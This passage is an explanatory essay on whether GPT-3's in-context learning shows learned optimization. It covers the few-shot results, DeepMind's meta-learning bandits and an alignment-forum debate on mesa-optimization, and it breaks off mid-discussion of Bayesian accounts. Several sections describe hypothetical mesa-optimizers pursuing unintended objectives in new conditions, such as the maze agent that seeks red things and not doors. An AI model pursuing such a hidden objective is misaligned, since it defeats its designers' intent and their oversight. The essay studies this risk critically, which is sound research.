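# GPT-3's in-context learning as evidence of learned optimization

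## What GPT-3 did, and what "learned optimization" means

GPT-3 is a language model, a neural network that predicts text, which OpenAI described in May 2020. The trained model drew attention because it often got a new case of a task right when its prompt contained a few solved examples, and did so more often than without them. Researchers call this in-context learning, which means that text or examples in the prompt improve a model's performance on a task while its weights (the numbers that training sets) stay fixed.

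The result was relevant to an existing worry among people who work on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what their makers intend. A year earlier, a group of researchers had asked what would follow if training produced a network that ran its own optimization process, with its own objective. OpenAI had trained GPT-3 only to predict text, and the model developed what looked like an ability to learn. Three separate questions are easy to confuse: whether this ability is a learning algorithm, whether such an algorithm counts as an optimizer, and whether it would have goals.

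### Weights, activations and the forward pass

GPT-3's training consisted of one exercise, predicting the next token. A token is a word or a piece of one; GPT-3's tokens average about 0.7 of a word. At each position in a training text the network puts out a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the training program checks how much probability went to the token that really came next. If that probability is p, the loss at that position is −log p, which is zero when the network was certain and right, and grows without limit as p falls toward zero. Gradient descent then lowers the average loss L. It shifts the adjustable numbers w of the network a little way in the direction that reduces L fastest:

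w ← w − η ∇L(w)

where η is a small step size. OpenAI repeated the step until the network had gone through 300 billion tokens, most of them from web pages and the rest from books and Wikipedia.

The adjustable numbers are called weights. The largest GPT-3 model has 175 billion of them, and they stay the same for every prompt once training stops. Activations are the intermediate results that the network computes afresh for each input. GPT-3 has 96 layers, and each layer computes a list of 12,288 activations for every token. It computes each list from the previous layer's lists for that token and the tokens before it. A forward pass is one run from the input through all the layers to a prediction. To write a sentence, the network makes one forward pass per token, adding each new token to the input before the next pass.

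An example seen during training makes a lasting change to the network's weights, whereas an example in a prompt changes only the activations, and its effect ends when the prompt is gone. The network computes p(next token | preceding tokens; w), where w is the weights, and prompting changes only the preceding tokens.

### Zero, one or a few examples

Before 2020, researchers usually adapted a language model to a task by fine-tuning it, which means updating its weights by further gradient descent on thousands to hundreds of thousands of labeled examples. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) left GPT-3's weights unchanged and put the task in the prompt instead. The zero-shot prompt contained an instruction in plain English and no solved examples, and the one-shot prompt contained one solved example. The few-shot prompt contained as many as fit in GPT-3's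 2,048-token context window, typically 10 to 100. Few-shot prompting means placing several solved examples in the prompt before the question. These terms stayed in use, and the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) divides in-context learning into the same three categories.

A test with invented words illustrates the procedure. The prompt defines a "whatpu" as a small, furry animal from Tanzania and gives a human-written example sentence about travelers in Africa who saw some very cute whatpus. It then defines doing a "farduddle" as jumping up and down really fast, and ends where the example sentence would go. GPT-3 supplied a sentence about a game of tag with a little sister, in which "she got really excited and she started doing these crazy farduddles."

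This prompt gives the network two things. The whatpu lines show a format, with the definition first and the usage second. The farduddle line gives a meaning, which the weights cannot have contained if the word is really new. GPT-3 went on to do the same for four more invented words, in one session and without retries. The last was "screeg," to swing a sword at something, which it conjugated as "screeghed" and used a little awkwardly. This demonstration was not scored, but Brown and colleagues did score other tasks that they built or borrowed to test quick adaptation.

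### The scores that fed the debate

Each arithmetic test had 2,000 random problems, such as "What is 48 plus 76?", and only the exact answer counted as correct. The analogy test had 374 multiple-choice questions of a type that appeared until 2005 on the SAT, an American college entrance exam. For example, the network had to choose which of five other pairs of words was related in the same way as "audacious" and "boldness". In the symbol task, the network had to recover a word that had random punctuation marks or spaces between its letters, such as "succession" from "s.u!c/c!e.s s i/o/n".

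OpenAI trained eight models of different sizes on the same number of tokens, so their results can be compared by size. The scores below come from the appendix of *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*. Each cell gives the percentage correct zero-shot, then few-shot. The few-shot prompts contained 50 examples for addition, 20 for analogies and 100 for the symbol task.

| Parameters | Two-digit addition | Three-digit addition | SAT analogies | Removing symbols |
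|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 0.70 → 2.00 | 0.10 → 0.15 | 35.6 → 30.5 | 0.00 → 0.11 |
| 1.3 billion | 0.85 → 4.50 | 0.10 → 0.55 | 44.1 → 40.6 | 0.00 → 4.18 |
| 6.7 billion | 2.54 → 11.9 | 0.25 → 0.90 | 49.2 → 51.9 | 0.42 → 11.0 |
| 13 billion | 15.4 → 55.5 | 1.40 → 8.40 | 52.7 → 53.5 | 0.89 → 27.3 |
| 175 billion | 76.9 → 100 | 34.2 → 80.4 | 53.7 → 65.2 | 8.26 → 67.2 |

People remembered the jump between the last two rows. With examples in the prompt, the 13-billion-parameter model got about 8% of three-digit additions right, and the full GPT-3 got about 80%. Subtraction improved similarly, from 52.4% to 98.9% on two-digit problems and from 9.2% to 94.2% on three-digit ones. The full model's accuracy fell quickly with longer numbers, to about 25% on four-digit additions and 9% on five-digit ones.

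On the analogies, the full model scored 65.2% few-shot, 59.1% one-shot and 53.7% zero-shot. Guessing would yield 20%, and the average college applicant scored 57%. The effect of model size on the use of examples is easiest to see on this task, because zero-shot scores had nearly stopped rising. Between 13 and 175 billion parameters, the zero-shot score rose by one point, while the few-shot score rose by almost twelve. The smallest model did worse with examples than without them.

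Brown and colleagues found the same tendency when they averaged over 42 benchmarks. Zero-shot accuracy rose steadily with model size, and few-shot accuracy rose faster. They tentatively suggested that larger models are better meta-learners, and they warned against treating the average as a rigorous measure. The caution seems right, because we would expect a steeper few-shot curve if larger networks were better at learning from examples, but also if they were better at telling from examples which of their existing abilities to use.

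Examples did not help on every task. GPT-3 scored 55.3%, near chance, at judging whether a word has the same sense in two sentences, even with 32 solved examples in its prompt. With 100 examples, it restored reversed words to their normal spelling in at most one case in 200.

### Had it seen the sums before?

GPT-3 could have memorized the answers to arithmetic problems, since the web is full of them. To check, Brown and colleagues searched the training data for their three-digit test problems in two forms, one with a plus sign and an equals sign and one with the word "plus." They found 17 of 2,000 addition problems (0.8%) and 2 of 2,000 subtraction problems. Wrong answers often came from failing to carry a 1, which they took as a sign that the network was attempting the computation.

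The search makes it unlikely that GPT-3 was recalling whole answers from memory. But the search covered only two forms, so it would have missed a sum in a ledger or a calorie count. A forgotten carry is also weaker evidence than it looks, since a system that had memorized single-digit sums and applied them column by column would make the same mistake.

Even if GPT-3 computes its answers, it may have learned how during training rather than from the prompt, which is a bigger limitation for the question of in-context learning. With no examples in the prompt, the full model got 76.9% of two-digit additions and 34.2% of three-digit additions right, so a good part of the skill was already in the weights, though examples raised the scores a lot. The search for memorized sums is evidence about whether GPT-3 learned arithmetic or a list of answers during training, but not about what, if anything,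 it learned from the prompt.

The letter puzzles are better evidence on that point because zero-shot performance on them was so poor. The rise from 8% to 67% on the symbol task is hard to attribute to a skill the model already had. Brown and colleagues wrote that the model "really does appear to learn these tasks at test time," though they admitted they could not be certain that such puzzles were missing from the training data. However, the instruction given with the puzzles asked for the letters to be unscrambled into a word, while in the symbol task the letters are already in order and the solver only has to delete the extra symbols. A network that could already do this might fail zero-shot because the instruction misdescribes the task, and succeed once the examples made the task clear.

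### An outer loop and an inner loop

Brown and colleagues proposed that next-token prediction could give rise to these abilities through two loops. The outer loop is training, in which gradient descent adjusts the weights over a great many texts. The inner loop, which they call in-context learning, runs inside a single text, within the forward pass. One text often contains the same small task many times over, as in a page of corrected misspellings or a vocabulary list in two languages. A network that picks up the pattern from the first few items will predict the later ones better, so gradient descent favors weights that make this possible. Meta-learning is the general term for training (the outer loop) that yields a system able to learn new tasks by itself (the inner loop).

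The word "learn" in that description is ambiguous, and Brown and colleagues address this in a footnote. They say their terms are meant to "remain agnostic" on whether the model learns a task "from scratch at inference time" or "simply recognizes patterns seen during training." They use "meta-learning" to cover both. So anyone who cites the GPT-3 paper as having shown that the model learns new tasks in its prompt is claiming more than Brown and colleagues did.

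"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" returns to this question in its limitations section and describes a spectrum. At one end, the training data contained demonstrations just like those in the prompt. Further along, the model recognizes a familiar task in an unfamiliar format, or adapts to a particular style of a general task such as question answering. At the far end, it learns an entirely new skill. The paper suggests that GPT-3's place on the spectrum probably varies from task to task. Translation clearly had to be learned in training, since a prompt of a few dozen sentences is too short to teach French. Unscrambling words and using made-up words seem most likely to involve new learning.

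The LAMBADA benchmark shows how much examples can improve accuracy without teaching the model anything. The task is to predict the last word of a passage, but an ordinary language model cannot tell from the text that the passage is about to end, so it spreads its probability over words that would continue the sentence. Brown and colleagues presented the test to GPT-3 as a series of fill-in-the-blank exercises, in which the examples showed that the answer should be exactly one word. Accuracy rose from 76.2% zero-shot to 86.4% few-shot. With a single example in that format it was 72.5%, lower than with none, and Brown and colleagues guessed that the models need several examples to recognize the pattern.

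### What counts as an optimizer

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues introduced the idea of an optimizer inside a trained network in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), a year before GPT-3. Their examples were mainly agents that act for reward, but they added that learned optimization could in principle arise in any sufficiently expressive system.

"Risks from Learned Optimization" defines an optimizer as a system that internally searches through a space of candidates, such as outputs, plans or policies, for those that score high on an objective explicitly represented within the system. Gradient descent qualifies because it searches through possible weights and scores them by the loss. So does a planning program that predicts the outcomes of several plans and picks the best. A bottle cap reliably keeps water in the bottle, but it doesn't qualify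 because the designer did the searching, not the cap. An ordinary image classifier is also a product of optimization, but it generally doesn't perform any itself.

The definition concerns the algorithm a system runs, so good results cannot settle whether the system is an optimizer. Evan Hubinger defended defining it this way on the podcast AXRP. He argued that two networks can behave identically on all their training data even though one searches for whatever serves an internal objective and the other uses a collection of heuristics. The two may then behave very differently in a new situation, which in his view is the case that matters for safety. Predicting which one training is likely to produce requires some idea of what each looks like inside. Other researchers have found the definition too narrow.

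When GPT-3 does arithmetic, it need not be optimizing by this definition. Adding two numbers column by column and carrying the 1 is a fixed procedure that doesn't involve generating or scoring candidate answers, so a network could do it flawlessly without being an optimizer. Anagrams seem more promising as evidence. Brown and colleagues remark that they require "some search," because the scrambled letters do not determine the word by a fixed rule. But they inferred this from the nature of the puzzle, not from examining the network, so it doesn't establish that the network itself meets the definition.

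Hubinger and colleagues call the training process that produces a model the base optimizer. This is usually some form of gradient descent on weights, and the criterion it uses to select among possible models is the base objective. If the resulting model itself runs an optimization algorithm, they call it a mesa-optimizer. They chose the prefix as the opposite of "meta" because this second optimizer is one level below the first. The term refers to the network itself, not to a separate agent inside it. The criterion the mesa-optimizer uses to select among its own options is the mesa-objective, which is whatever objective the base optimizer found that gave good results in training, rather than one a programmer wrote.

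In their toy example, an agent learns to navigate mazes and earns a reward for reaching a door. All the doors are red during training, so an agent that pursues doors and an agent that pursues red things earn the same reward, and training cannot distinguish them. In a maze with blue doors and red objects that are not doors, the agent that pursues red things will navigate very competently to the wrong place. Hubinger and colleagues also compare humans with the evolutionary process that produced them, as an evocative analogy that they do not expect to survive close scrutiny. Evolution selected for the spread of genes, but people want other things, and some decide not to have children.

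Such a system could be dangerous because it might run a powerful optimization process that its programmers never intended, and take extreme actions to achieve its mesa-objective. That objective may match the base objective only on the training data, so in new conditions the network could competently pursue something nobody wanted. In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues wrote that existing systems did not produce dangerous mesa-optimizers, and that the conditions under which training produces mesa-optimizers at all were very poorly understood.

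GPT-3 looked like a candidate because its outer loop is a base optimizer, with prediction loss as the base objective, and its inner loop sits where a mesa-optimizer would. Hubinger and colleagues had also pointed to earlier experiments in which recurrent networks, an older design that reads its input step by step, learned optimization algorithms. But GPT-3's inner loop resembles a mesa-optimizer only in its position. An inner loop that improves with examples might search through candidate rules and score how well each fits the examples, or it might improve without any such search, and the results in the GPT-3 paper do not distinguish between the two.

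Some alignment researchers took the few-shot results as a sign that training had produced a learning algorithm inside a text predictor, and possibly an optimizer with its own objective. Others held that GPT-3 was only conditioning on its input, as any text predictor does, or recognizing tasks it had learned in training. In late 2022, several papers claimed more specifically that transformers (GPT-3's type of network) carry out gradient descent in their activations while processing a prompt.

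## The view that GPT-3 had learned how to learn

The idea that GPT-3 had acquired a learning algorithm had a precedent. In 2016, researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, trained a network on a long series of small gambling problems and then froze its weights. The network still got better at each new problem with practice. To people already worried about learned optimization, GPT-3's few-shot scores looked like the same effect in a much larger system.

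### A network that adapted with frozen weights

The gambling problems were bandits, named after the slot machine. Each arm of a bandit pays out with a probability the player does not know. The player has a limited number of pulls and has to use some of them to find out which arm is better, and can use the rest to collect from it. DeepMind trained its network on these problems by reinforcement learning, which adjusts the weights to make actions that led to reward more likely.

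Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to reinforcement learn*, trained a small recurrent network, which carries a set of activations, its hidden state, from each step of its input to the next. In the simplest experiment, the network chose between the two arms of a bandit. At the start of each episode, the training program reset the hidden state and drew a new payout probability for each arm at random between 0 and 1. The network then had 100 pulls. Before each pull, it received its previous choice, the resulting reward and the number of the pull. After 20,000 episodes, the researchers fixed the weights by setting the learning rate to zero and ran the network on 300 new episodes.

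They scored the network by its cumulative regret, the expected reward it lost by pulling the worse arm:

R = Σₜ (μ* − μ(aₜ)), for pulls t = 1 to T

Here μ* is the expected reward of the best arm, and μ(aₜ) is the expected reward of the arm that the network chose on pull t. The frozen network had less regret than two standard bandit algorithms, UCB and Thompson sampling, but more than Gittins indices, which are optimal for this problem. When the researchers withheld the reward input, performance fell to chance. The published curves average the best five of 100 training configurations, so they show what this kind of training can produce rather than what it usually produces.

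Since the weights were fixed, any adaptation within an episode had to happen in the hidden state. Wang and colleagues concluded that training had produced a second reinforcement learning algorithm inside the network, one that could differ a lot from the algorithm that trained it. One sign of this was that the learned algorithm closely fitted the training problems. In some experiments the two arms' payout probabilities always added up to 1, so a bad result from one arm was evidence that the other had a higher payout probability. Networks trained on such bandits did about as well as Gittins indices on them, and better than a network trained on independent arms. They did worse when the arms were independent.

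Another experiment had eleven arms and only five pulls. One arm gave a reward of 5, nine gave 1, and the last gave between 0.1 and 1, with the amount encoding which arm gave 5. On the first pull, this informative arm had an expected reward of 0.55, against 1.4 for any other arm. The network pulled it first anyway and then got 5 on each remaining pull, which neither UCB nor Thompson sampling did. Giving up reward for information is sophisticated, but the strategy fits in one fixed instruction, to pull the informative arm and then the arm it indicates. Training had already found that instruction, so during an episode the network learned only which arm was the good one.

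In a bandit task whose payout probabilities sometimes hold steady and sometimes fluctuate, a good player gives recent results more weight when the probabilities are changing. Wang, Kurth-Nelson and Botvinick (2018), in *Nature Neuroscience*, found that a network with frozen weights did this, much as human players had in an earlier study. Its estimated learning rates were orders of magnitude larger than the 0.00005 used by the algorithm that had trained it, and about 37% of its units tracked how volatile the payouts were. So the network was adjusting how quickly it learned as well as which arm it chose.

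The effect does not seem to require reward. Wang and colleagues credit the basic method to Sepp Hochreiter and colleagues, who in 2001 trained recurrent networks on a series of mathematical functions. At each step the network received a new x and the correct y for the previous x, and had to output the y for the new x. After enough training, it could improve on unfamiliar functions with its weights held constant. This setup closely resembles a few-shot prompt, with x as the question and y as the answer.

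### Scholl's post on Botvinick

In August 2020, Adam Scholl brought the DeepMind work into the alignment debate with a post about an interview with Matt Botvinick, DeepMind's director of neuroscience research. Botvinick said that the second learning algorithm had emerged "out of thin air." According to Scholl, the researchers had not been trying to build a learner, and they believed one would appear in any system with memory that was trained by reinforcement learning on related tasks. Scholl called this "a relatively clear example of mesa-optimization" and wrote that it had alarmed him.

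Scholl's post was for a time the highest-rated on its forum. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, objected that any policy must depend on its observations when it cannot see everything it needs to know. Scholl then added a note that Shah and Evan Hubinger, among others, disagreed with his interpretation. Hubinger's disagreement is notable because he had helped define mesa-optimization and was among those who most expected language models to learn from their prompts. Improvement after the weights are frozen does not show whether a network is a mesa-optimizer.

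Scholl's summary also made the result sound more spontaneous than it was in the published experiments. Wang and colleagues described their key idea as training a recurrent network to implement its own learning procedure. They gave the network its own rewards as input and chose problems on which no fixed choice of arm would do well. In *RL²* (2016), Duan, Schulman and colleagues at Berkeley and OpenAI set out to use slow training to encode a fast learning algorithm in a recurrent network's weights. Their trained network performed nearly as well as human-designed algorithms on new problems. These experiments are good evidence that ordinary training can find a learning procedure when the tasks call for one, but weaker evidence that it will do so when nobody has arranged the tasks for that purpose. GPT-3 was more surprising because its training tasks had not been arranged that way.

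Scholl reported that the inner algorithm was model-based, meaning it used an internal model of its environment to work out the consequences of actions, although the algorithm that trained it was not. Such a learner would be closer to the 2019 definition of an optimizer. The evidence came from a two-stage task, in which the learner's choices followed a pattern that neuroscientists usually interpret as planning. But Wang and colleagues had warned in 2016 that a system without a model can produce the same pattern if it represents its situation in the right way, and they suspected that their own network did this.

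### Hubinger's argument from timing

Abram Demski, an alignment researcher who responded to Scholl's post with one of his own, admitted that it "sounds a bit absurd" for training to build a second learning algorithm inside a network when it already has one outside. He suggested that this might happen because the outer algorithm is too slow or receives rewards too rarely. Another commenter suggested that the inner algorithm can specialize. For example, a network that has learned to adapt to many variants of a robot hand will adapt to a new hand much faster than general-purpose training could, but it will be useless at a video game.

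Hubinger proposed a more general reason, under which the inner learner is a necessity rather than an improvement. His argument has four steps:

1. A training algorithm can correct a model's answer only after the model has given it.
2. On some tasks, a good answer depends on information that first appears in the current episode or prompt.
3. Suppose that every practical way of using this information well involves some operation f. Then either the model performs f, or the training algorithm performs f and puts the result into the weights.
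4. The training algorithm cannot do this in time, because its update comes after the answer. So a model that answers well must perform f itself.

A sceptic in the thread replied that reinforcement learning can update the weights after every action. In a bandit with 100 pulls, the training algorithm could use the result of the first pull before the second. The timing argument would then apply only within a single step, and the sceptic could not see how anything worth calling learning could happen there. Learning suggests a lasting change, and by the time a lasting change mattered, the training algorithm could already have made the same change. The sceptic asked for an example of a task that requires learning within a single step.

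Hubinger used the example of language modeling. He argued that to predict what a person will write next, a model has to learn from the prompt what that person is trying to do. This answers the objection well, because GPT-3 receives the whole prompt before it makes its next prediction, and nothing updates its weights between the fourth solved example and the fifth. Even training updates the weights on a passage only after the network has made its predictions for that passage. If the first four examples make the fifth easier to predict, the network's activations must be responsible.

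The sceptic conceded this much, and imagined a future GPT that wrote original proofs using new mathematical definitions it was given. Such a model would have to learn in the everyday sense of the word. But the discussion had started with a reinforcement learner inside a network, and the sceptic did not think that a task requiring everyday learning would necessarily require one.

Hubinger said that he had deliberately left the word "learning" vague because his argument did not depend on any particular kind. This makes the argument hard to refute, but it also means that the conclusion reveals very little about the operation the model performs on the prompt. The model could be fitting a new rule to the examples, or recognizing which of many familiar tasks they belong to. Both use information from the prompt, so neither can be done in advance and stored in the weights. The argument also applies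 only where the model answers well, so it does not cover tasks that GPT-3 failed, such as reversing words.

In the same discussion, Hubinger wrote that predicting text "ticks all of the boxes" for producing mesa-optimizers, and that he had long thought so. He was agreeing with Demski that a learner inside a text predictor need not be any less agent-like than one inside a reinforcement learning system. This claim about what the task could produce goes beyond the timing argument. The 2019 definition requires a system to search through options and score them, and a model may have to learn from its prompt without doing that.

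### Rereading instead of remembering

DeepMind's recurrent network passed its hidden state forward, so information from the first pull was still available at the fiftieth. GPT-3 had no memory in the same sense, because only the text carries over from one forward pass to the next. If learning in activations depends on a state that accumulates, the bandit experiments may be a poor guide to GPT-3. Demski took this objection seriously but asked why the lack of recurrence should count against GPT-3 if it could get the same results by reconstructing everything from the text at every step.

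One commenter argued that there is no real difference between the two. A recurrent network computes its state h from the previous state and the new input x:

hₜ = F(hₜ₋₁, xₜ)

The previous state was computed from earlier inputs, so once the starting state is fixed, hₜ depends only on x₁ to xₜ. A transformer that receives all of those inputs could in principle compute the same thing, if it is large and deep enough. By the same reasoning, a GPT whose context window held only one token could not learn from context, just like a recurrent network without a hidden state.

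GPT-3's design mostly supports this. Its activations for a token depend only on that token and the ones before it, so each new pass reproduces the same activations for the earlier part of the prompt. Whatever the network extracts from the third example is therefore available again when it processes the tenth. However, a recurrent network that has processed 2,000 tokens has applied its update function 2,000 times in a row, while GPT-3 has only 96 layers, so it cannot imitate every long sequential procedure in one pass.

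Another participant tried to find a case where the difference would matter. A player has to announce f(z), where z is a secret random number and f is a function that is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse, and must reveal z afterwards. A recurrent network can keep z in its hidden state. A transformer can look back only at the announced value, so it would have to reverse f to recover z. But the participant soon noticed that if the input contains random bits, the transformer can compute z from them and recompute it later, and conceded that transformers are no worse than recurrent networks in this respect. The example would have been a weak objection to few-shot learning anyway, because a transformer can still look back at the solved examples in its prompt.

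Another commenter thought the practical difference was that a recurrent network controls what is stored in its memory, while GPT-3's history comes from outside. This is true of the prompt, but less true once GPT-3 starts generating text, because each token it produces becomes part of its input for the next one.

### Why varied text might produce a learner

According to the necessity argument, a model that does well must be using its prompt, but the argument doesn't explain how training on web text would produce such a model. Gwern (2020) tried to explain this in the essay *The Scaling Hypothesis*. Brown and colleagues at OpenAI had declined to say whether GPT-3 learned new tasks or recognized old ones. Gwern was less cautious, writing that GPT-3 had "learned how to follow directions and learn new tasks from a few examples," although nobody had designed it for meta-learning.

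Gwern views GPT-3's attention mechanism as a set of "fast weights." Attention is the part of a transformer that brings information from earlier tokens to the current one. It computes how much each earlier token should count, and these amounts change with the prompt, so they could serve as weights that adapt to a new task.

Gwern's explanation of how this would happen starts from the observation that "neural nets are lazy." A large network contains many possible partial solutions, and the quickest to learn are those that memorize data or rely on superficial patterns. Memorizing sums works at first, and a network could store tens of thousands of them in the space that a general method of addition would take up. But the web contains far too many sums to store. As training goes on, the memorizing solution either fails on new cases or grows too large, and actual addition becomes the simplest way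 to predict the text. Gwern thinks that the same thing then happens with whole tasks. If the tasks in the data keep varying slightly from one text to the next, learning each one separately becomes impractical, and a more general procedure that works out the task from the text predicts better.

Other systems offered some parallels. Agents trained on a few hundred levels of a video game learned those levels individually and did badly on others, while agents trained on thousands began to cope with levels they had never seen. Gwern also cited the DeepMind papers and quoted Botvinick, who said of the bandit result, "You can't stop it." Gwern supposed that GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, had been too small to learn how to learn or had not trained for long enough.

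The account fits the rise in few-shot scores with model size, and it gives a reason to expect that GPT-3 learned how to learn even though its designers did not set up a series of tasks. But it is a hypothesis about what happened in training, and Gwern did not examine GPT-3's attention layers to test it. How strongly training favors general procedures depends on how varied the tasks in the training text are. If the same few thousand tasks account for most of what can be predicted in the text, a network could also do well by learning those tasks separately and learning to tell them apart.

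Gwern attributed some of GPT-3's failures to its tokens, which often stand for several letters or digits at once and so make individual characters hard to manipulate. According to Gwern, putting commas into the numbers markedly improved five-digit addition, and the tokens also explain much of the poor performance on scrambled words. If so, low scores on these tasks are not good evidence that the model was unable to learn from examples, because it may have had trouble distinguishing individual characters.

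Gwern described what meta-learners acquire as a form of Bayesian inference. Bayesian inference starts with a prior, a set of probabilities for the possible tasks, and revises them as examples come in. Training on many tasks supplies the prior, and a few examples are then enough to reach a confident answer. The 2024 review *Modelling cognitive flexibility with deep neural networks* supports the comparison for reinforcement learning, citing a formal connection between Bayesian inference and DeepMind's kind of meta-learning. This makes it hard to separate learning from mere prediction, because a network that revises its probabilities correctly is doing both.

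### Demski's spectrum

Demski illustrated the difficulty with weather prediction. Suppose that rain always comes in pairs of days. A system that predicts rain after a first rainy day has learned a fact about the climate. If instead a longer run of rain makes further rain more likely, the system will get better at predicting rain as it sees more rainy days, even with its weights frozen, which looks a little like learning from examples. If the patterns themselves also change, so that rain sometimes alternates with sun and sometimes follows a repeating cycle, a good predictor has to work out the current pattern from recent days. It then resembles a general-purpose learning algorithm, though each step added only a better model of the weather.

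Demski placed systems on a spectrum, from "just learning the task" to learning how to learn, according to how general their learning is. A program that plays the video game Pong by tracking the ball is near the first end. It responds to the ball's position, but few people would say that it learns where the ball is. For GPT-3, the question was whether it was "locating the task" among those it had acquired in training, or "learning on the fly." He thought the boundary was very fuzzy, but that a system's position on the spectrum still mattered for safety. The training data constrain a system's behavior closely if it only locates tasks, but much less closely if it learns on the fly, which in his view leaves more room for it to pursue a goal that nobody intended.

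Demski at first called the DeepMind result significant evidence that mesa-optimization was common. After Shah pointed out that it was about bandits, Demski admitted that he had not read the paper closely enough to know what the experiments were, and called the result only "a small amount of evidence." He still concluded that systems with unintended goals were likely to arise in practice, because the idea of a spectrum had persuaded him. He had previously thought of such a failure as a black swan, a rare event that would come without warning. But if learning comes in degrees, and larger models keep moving toward the general end of the spectrum, there is no obvious point at which they should stop.

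This is a reasonable argument about future systems, but it depends on the trend continuing, and it doesn't show how far GPT-3 had already gone. Demski was unsure about that. He used the example of a prompt that asks for literary parodies of Harry Potter. GPT-3 would draw heavily on what it had learned in training, and could not learn to do the same in an alien language with its weights frozen. Yet it would also be doing something new after a minimal demonstration. He leaned toward thinking that there is a meaningful difference between a general-purpose learning algorithm and a very good conditional model, meaning one that predicts well given what it has just read. He wrote that he had no idea which of the two DeepMind's networks had acquired.

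## The view that GPT-3 was conditioning on its prompt

When Rohin Shah objected to Scholl's post in 2020, he accepted that DeepMind's bandit-playing network improved with its weights frozen, but thought anyone should have expected it to. The network was conditioning on its observations, meaning its output depended on what it had received so far. A network that ignored past rewards would have played badly. The same reasoning applies to GPT-3, because a good text predictor has to use the preceding text.

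### Why adaptation is weak evidence of search

Shah argues that a network trained on bandits should adapt within an episode. A bandit player cannot see the payout probabilities, so the best way to play depends on past rewards, and reinforcement learning usually finds a good way to play when the problem is simple and data are plentiful. Shah therefore thinks seeing such a network adapt should not change anyone's mind about mesa-optimization.

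Very simple systems also need to use their history. *Detecting partial observability in decision processes and improving value with memory* (2022) describes a small environment in which two different states look identical to the agent. To get the maximum reward, the agent has to use its history to tell them apart. Remembering a single fact could be enough to do this, and few people would call that a search algorithm.

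The objection can be written in terms of odds. Let A be the observation that a network adapts with frozen weights, and S the hypothesis that its weights encode a search algorithm. Bayes' rule says:

P(S | A) / P(not S | A) = [P(A | S) / P(A | not S)] × [P(S) / P(not S)]

If a well-trained network would adapt with or without a search algorithm, the first ratio on the right is close to 1, and the odds of S barely change.

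Shah accepted that the bandit network had learned a learning algorithm, but he objected to treating this as news about mesa-optimization. He thought people were using that term in two ways. One meaning is that the weights encode a search algorithm, and he considered the bandit result roughly zero evidence for that. The other is only that a trained system will learn without further gradient descent, and he could not imagine an intelligent system that would not. Part of the disagreement is therefore about what the term means. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) likewise notes that deployed language models do not learn in the conventional machine-learning sense.

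Scholl replied that experienced machine-learning researchers had presented the result as a discovery. Shah admitted that this counted against his claim that the result was obvious. The network in *RL²* learned to find its way through new mazes, and Scholl also found it hard to imagine how it could do so without something like search. But an agent can search a maze by walking through it and remembering the dead ends, without comparing candidate routes internally.

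The weakest step in Shah's argument, when applied to GPT-3, is the assumption that training gets close to the best possible behavior. He acknowledged that deep learning does not guarantee this. The assumption is safe for a two-armed bandit, but the best possible predictor of web text could do many things that GPT-3 could not. It was not obvious in advance that training would get far enough for few-shot prompting to work, so the GPT-3 result was informative about what training can achieve, even if it revealed little about search.

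Shah seems to have thought so too. In his summary of the GPT-3 paper for the Alignment Newsletter, he called the model a powerful demonstration that gradient descent on sufficiently diverse tasks could lead to general reasoning abilities. He wrote that it gave some support to the worry about learned optimization, but specified that the support was for networks learning to "reason generally," not to "perform search" in pursuit of a mesa-objective.

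He was also puzzled that GPT-3 should need 50 solved additions to work out that the task is addition, when "addition" could mean hardly anything else. He noted that larger models needed fewer examples to reach a given score. OpenAI put 50 examples in the prompt, but GPT-3 may not have needed that many. His question is still a good test for any theory in which examples only identify the task.

### How training on many tasks leads to Bayesian prediction

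One commenter on Scholl's post suggested that a network could do well at a task like DeepMind's with a crude rule, such as usually choosing the option that had given the most reward in the last ten steps. Another participant replied that the networks seemed to be doing something better, tracking exactly the facts that an ideal Bayesian would need. The theory behind this reply comes from *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang and colleagues, 2019), a DeepMind report co-written by several of the people who ran the bandit experiments.

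Their simplest case is pure prediction. The training program draws a task θ at random with probability P(θ), and the task then generates a sequence x₁, x₂ and so on. The network has to predict each symbol from the ones before it, with the same −log p loss as GPT-3. It never sees θ, so all that matters for its average loss is how often each whole sequence τ occurs across all the tasks:

P(τ) = Σ_θ P(θ) P(τ | θ)

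If the network gives sequence τ the probability π(τ), its expected loss is −Σ_τ P(τ) log π(τ). A standard result in information theory says that this is smallest when π(τ) = P(τ). The best network therefore predicts with the mixture of all the tasks, and its prediction for the next symbol is:

π(xₜ | x₁…xₜ₋₁) = Σ_θ P(θ | x₁…xₜ₋₁) P(xₜ | θ, x₁…xₜ₋₁)

The network weights the prediction each task would make by how probable that task is given the symbols so far. These weights change as the sequence goes on, so the network adapts even though its parameters stay fixed. Bayes' rule follows from minimizing prediction loss over many tasks, so nobody has to program it in.

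Ortega and colleagues illustrated this with coins of unknown bias. If every bias is equally likely beforehand, the best estimate of the probability of heads after n tosses is (heads + 1)/(n + 2). After two heads and a tail, for example, it is 3/5. An ideal predictor needs to store only the two counts, so heads-tails and tails-heads should leave it in the same state. They trained a small recurrent network on sequences of ten tosses and plotted its memory states in two dimensions. The states formed a lattice very similar to the one the theory predicts.

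This experiment is rare in checking the inside of the network as well as its predictions, but the network had only 20 memory cells and predicted coin flips. The proof also assumes that the network can represent the best predictor and that training finds it, which Ortega and colleagues call "a very strong assumption." The network's predictions may stop being Bayesian on sequences longer than those in training.

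They also argued that meta-learning can arise when nobody has set up separate tasks. An agent with limited memory that reads one endless stream will repeatedly return to the same memory state, and each stretch between two returns acts like a fresh task. They wrote that it is then hard to control what the agent learns to do, and described this as an open problem in AI safety.

### Prompts as evidence about a hidden concept

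GPT-3's training data did not come in neatly separated tasks, and few-shot prompts look unlike most text on the web. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, tried to show that the Bayesian account works anyway. They start from the fact that documents are coherent. A biography tends to go from a person's name to their nationality and then to their occupation, so a model that works out early on that it is reading a biography will predict the rest better. They call this hidden property of a document its concept. When a prompt says that Albert Einstein was German and Mahatma Gandhi was Indian, and then ends with "Marie Curie was," the model can infer the same concept and predict "Polish." In their formula, the model averages over the possible concepts:

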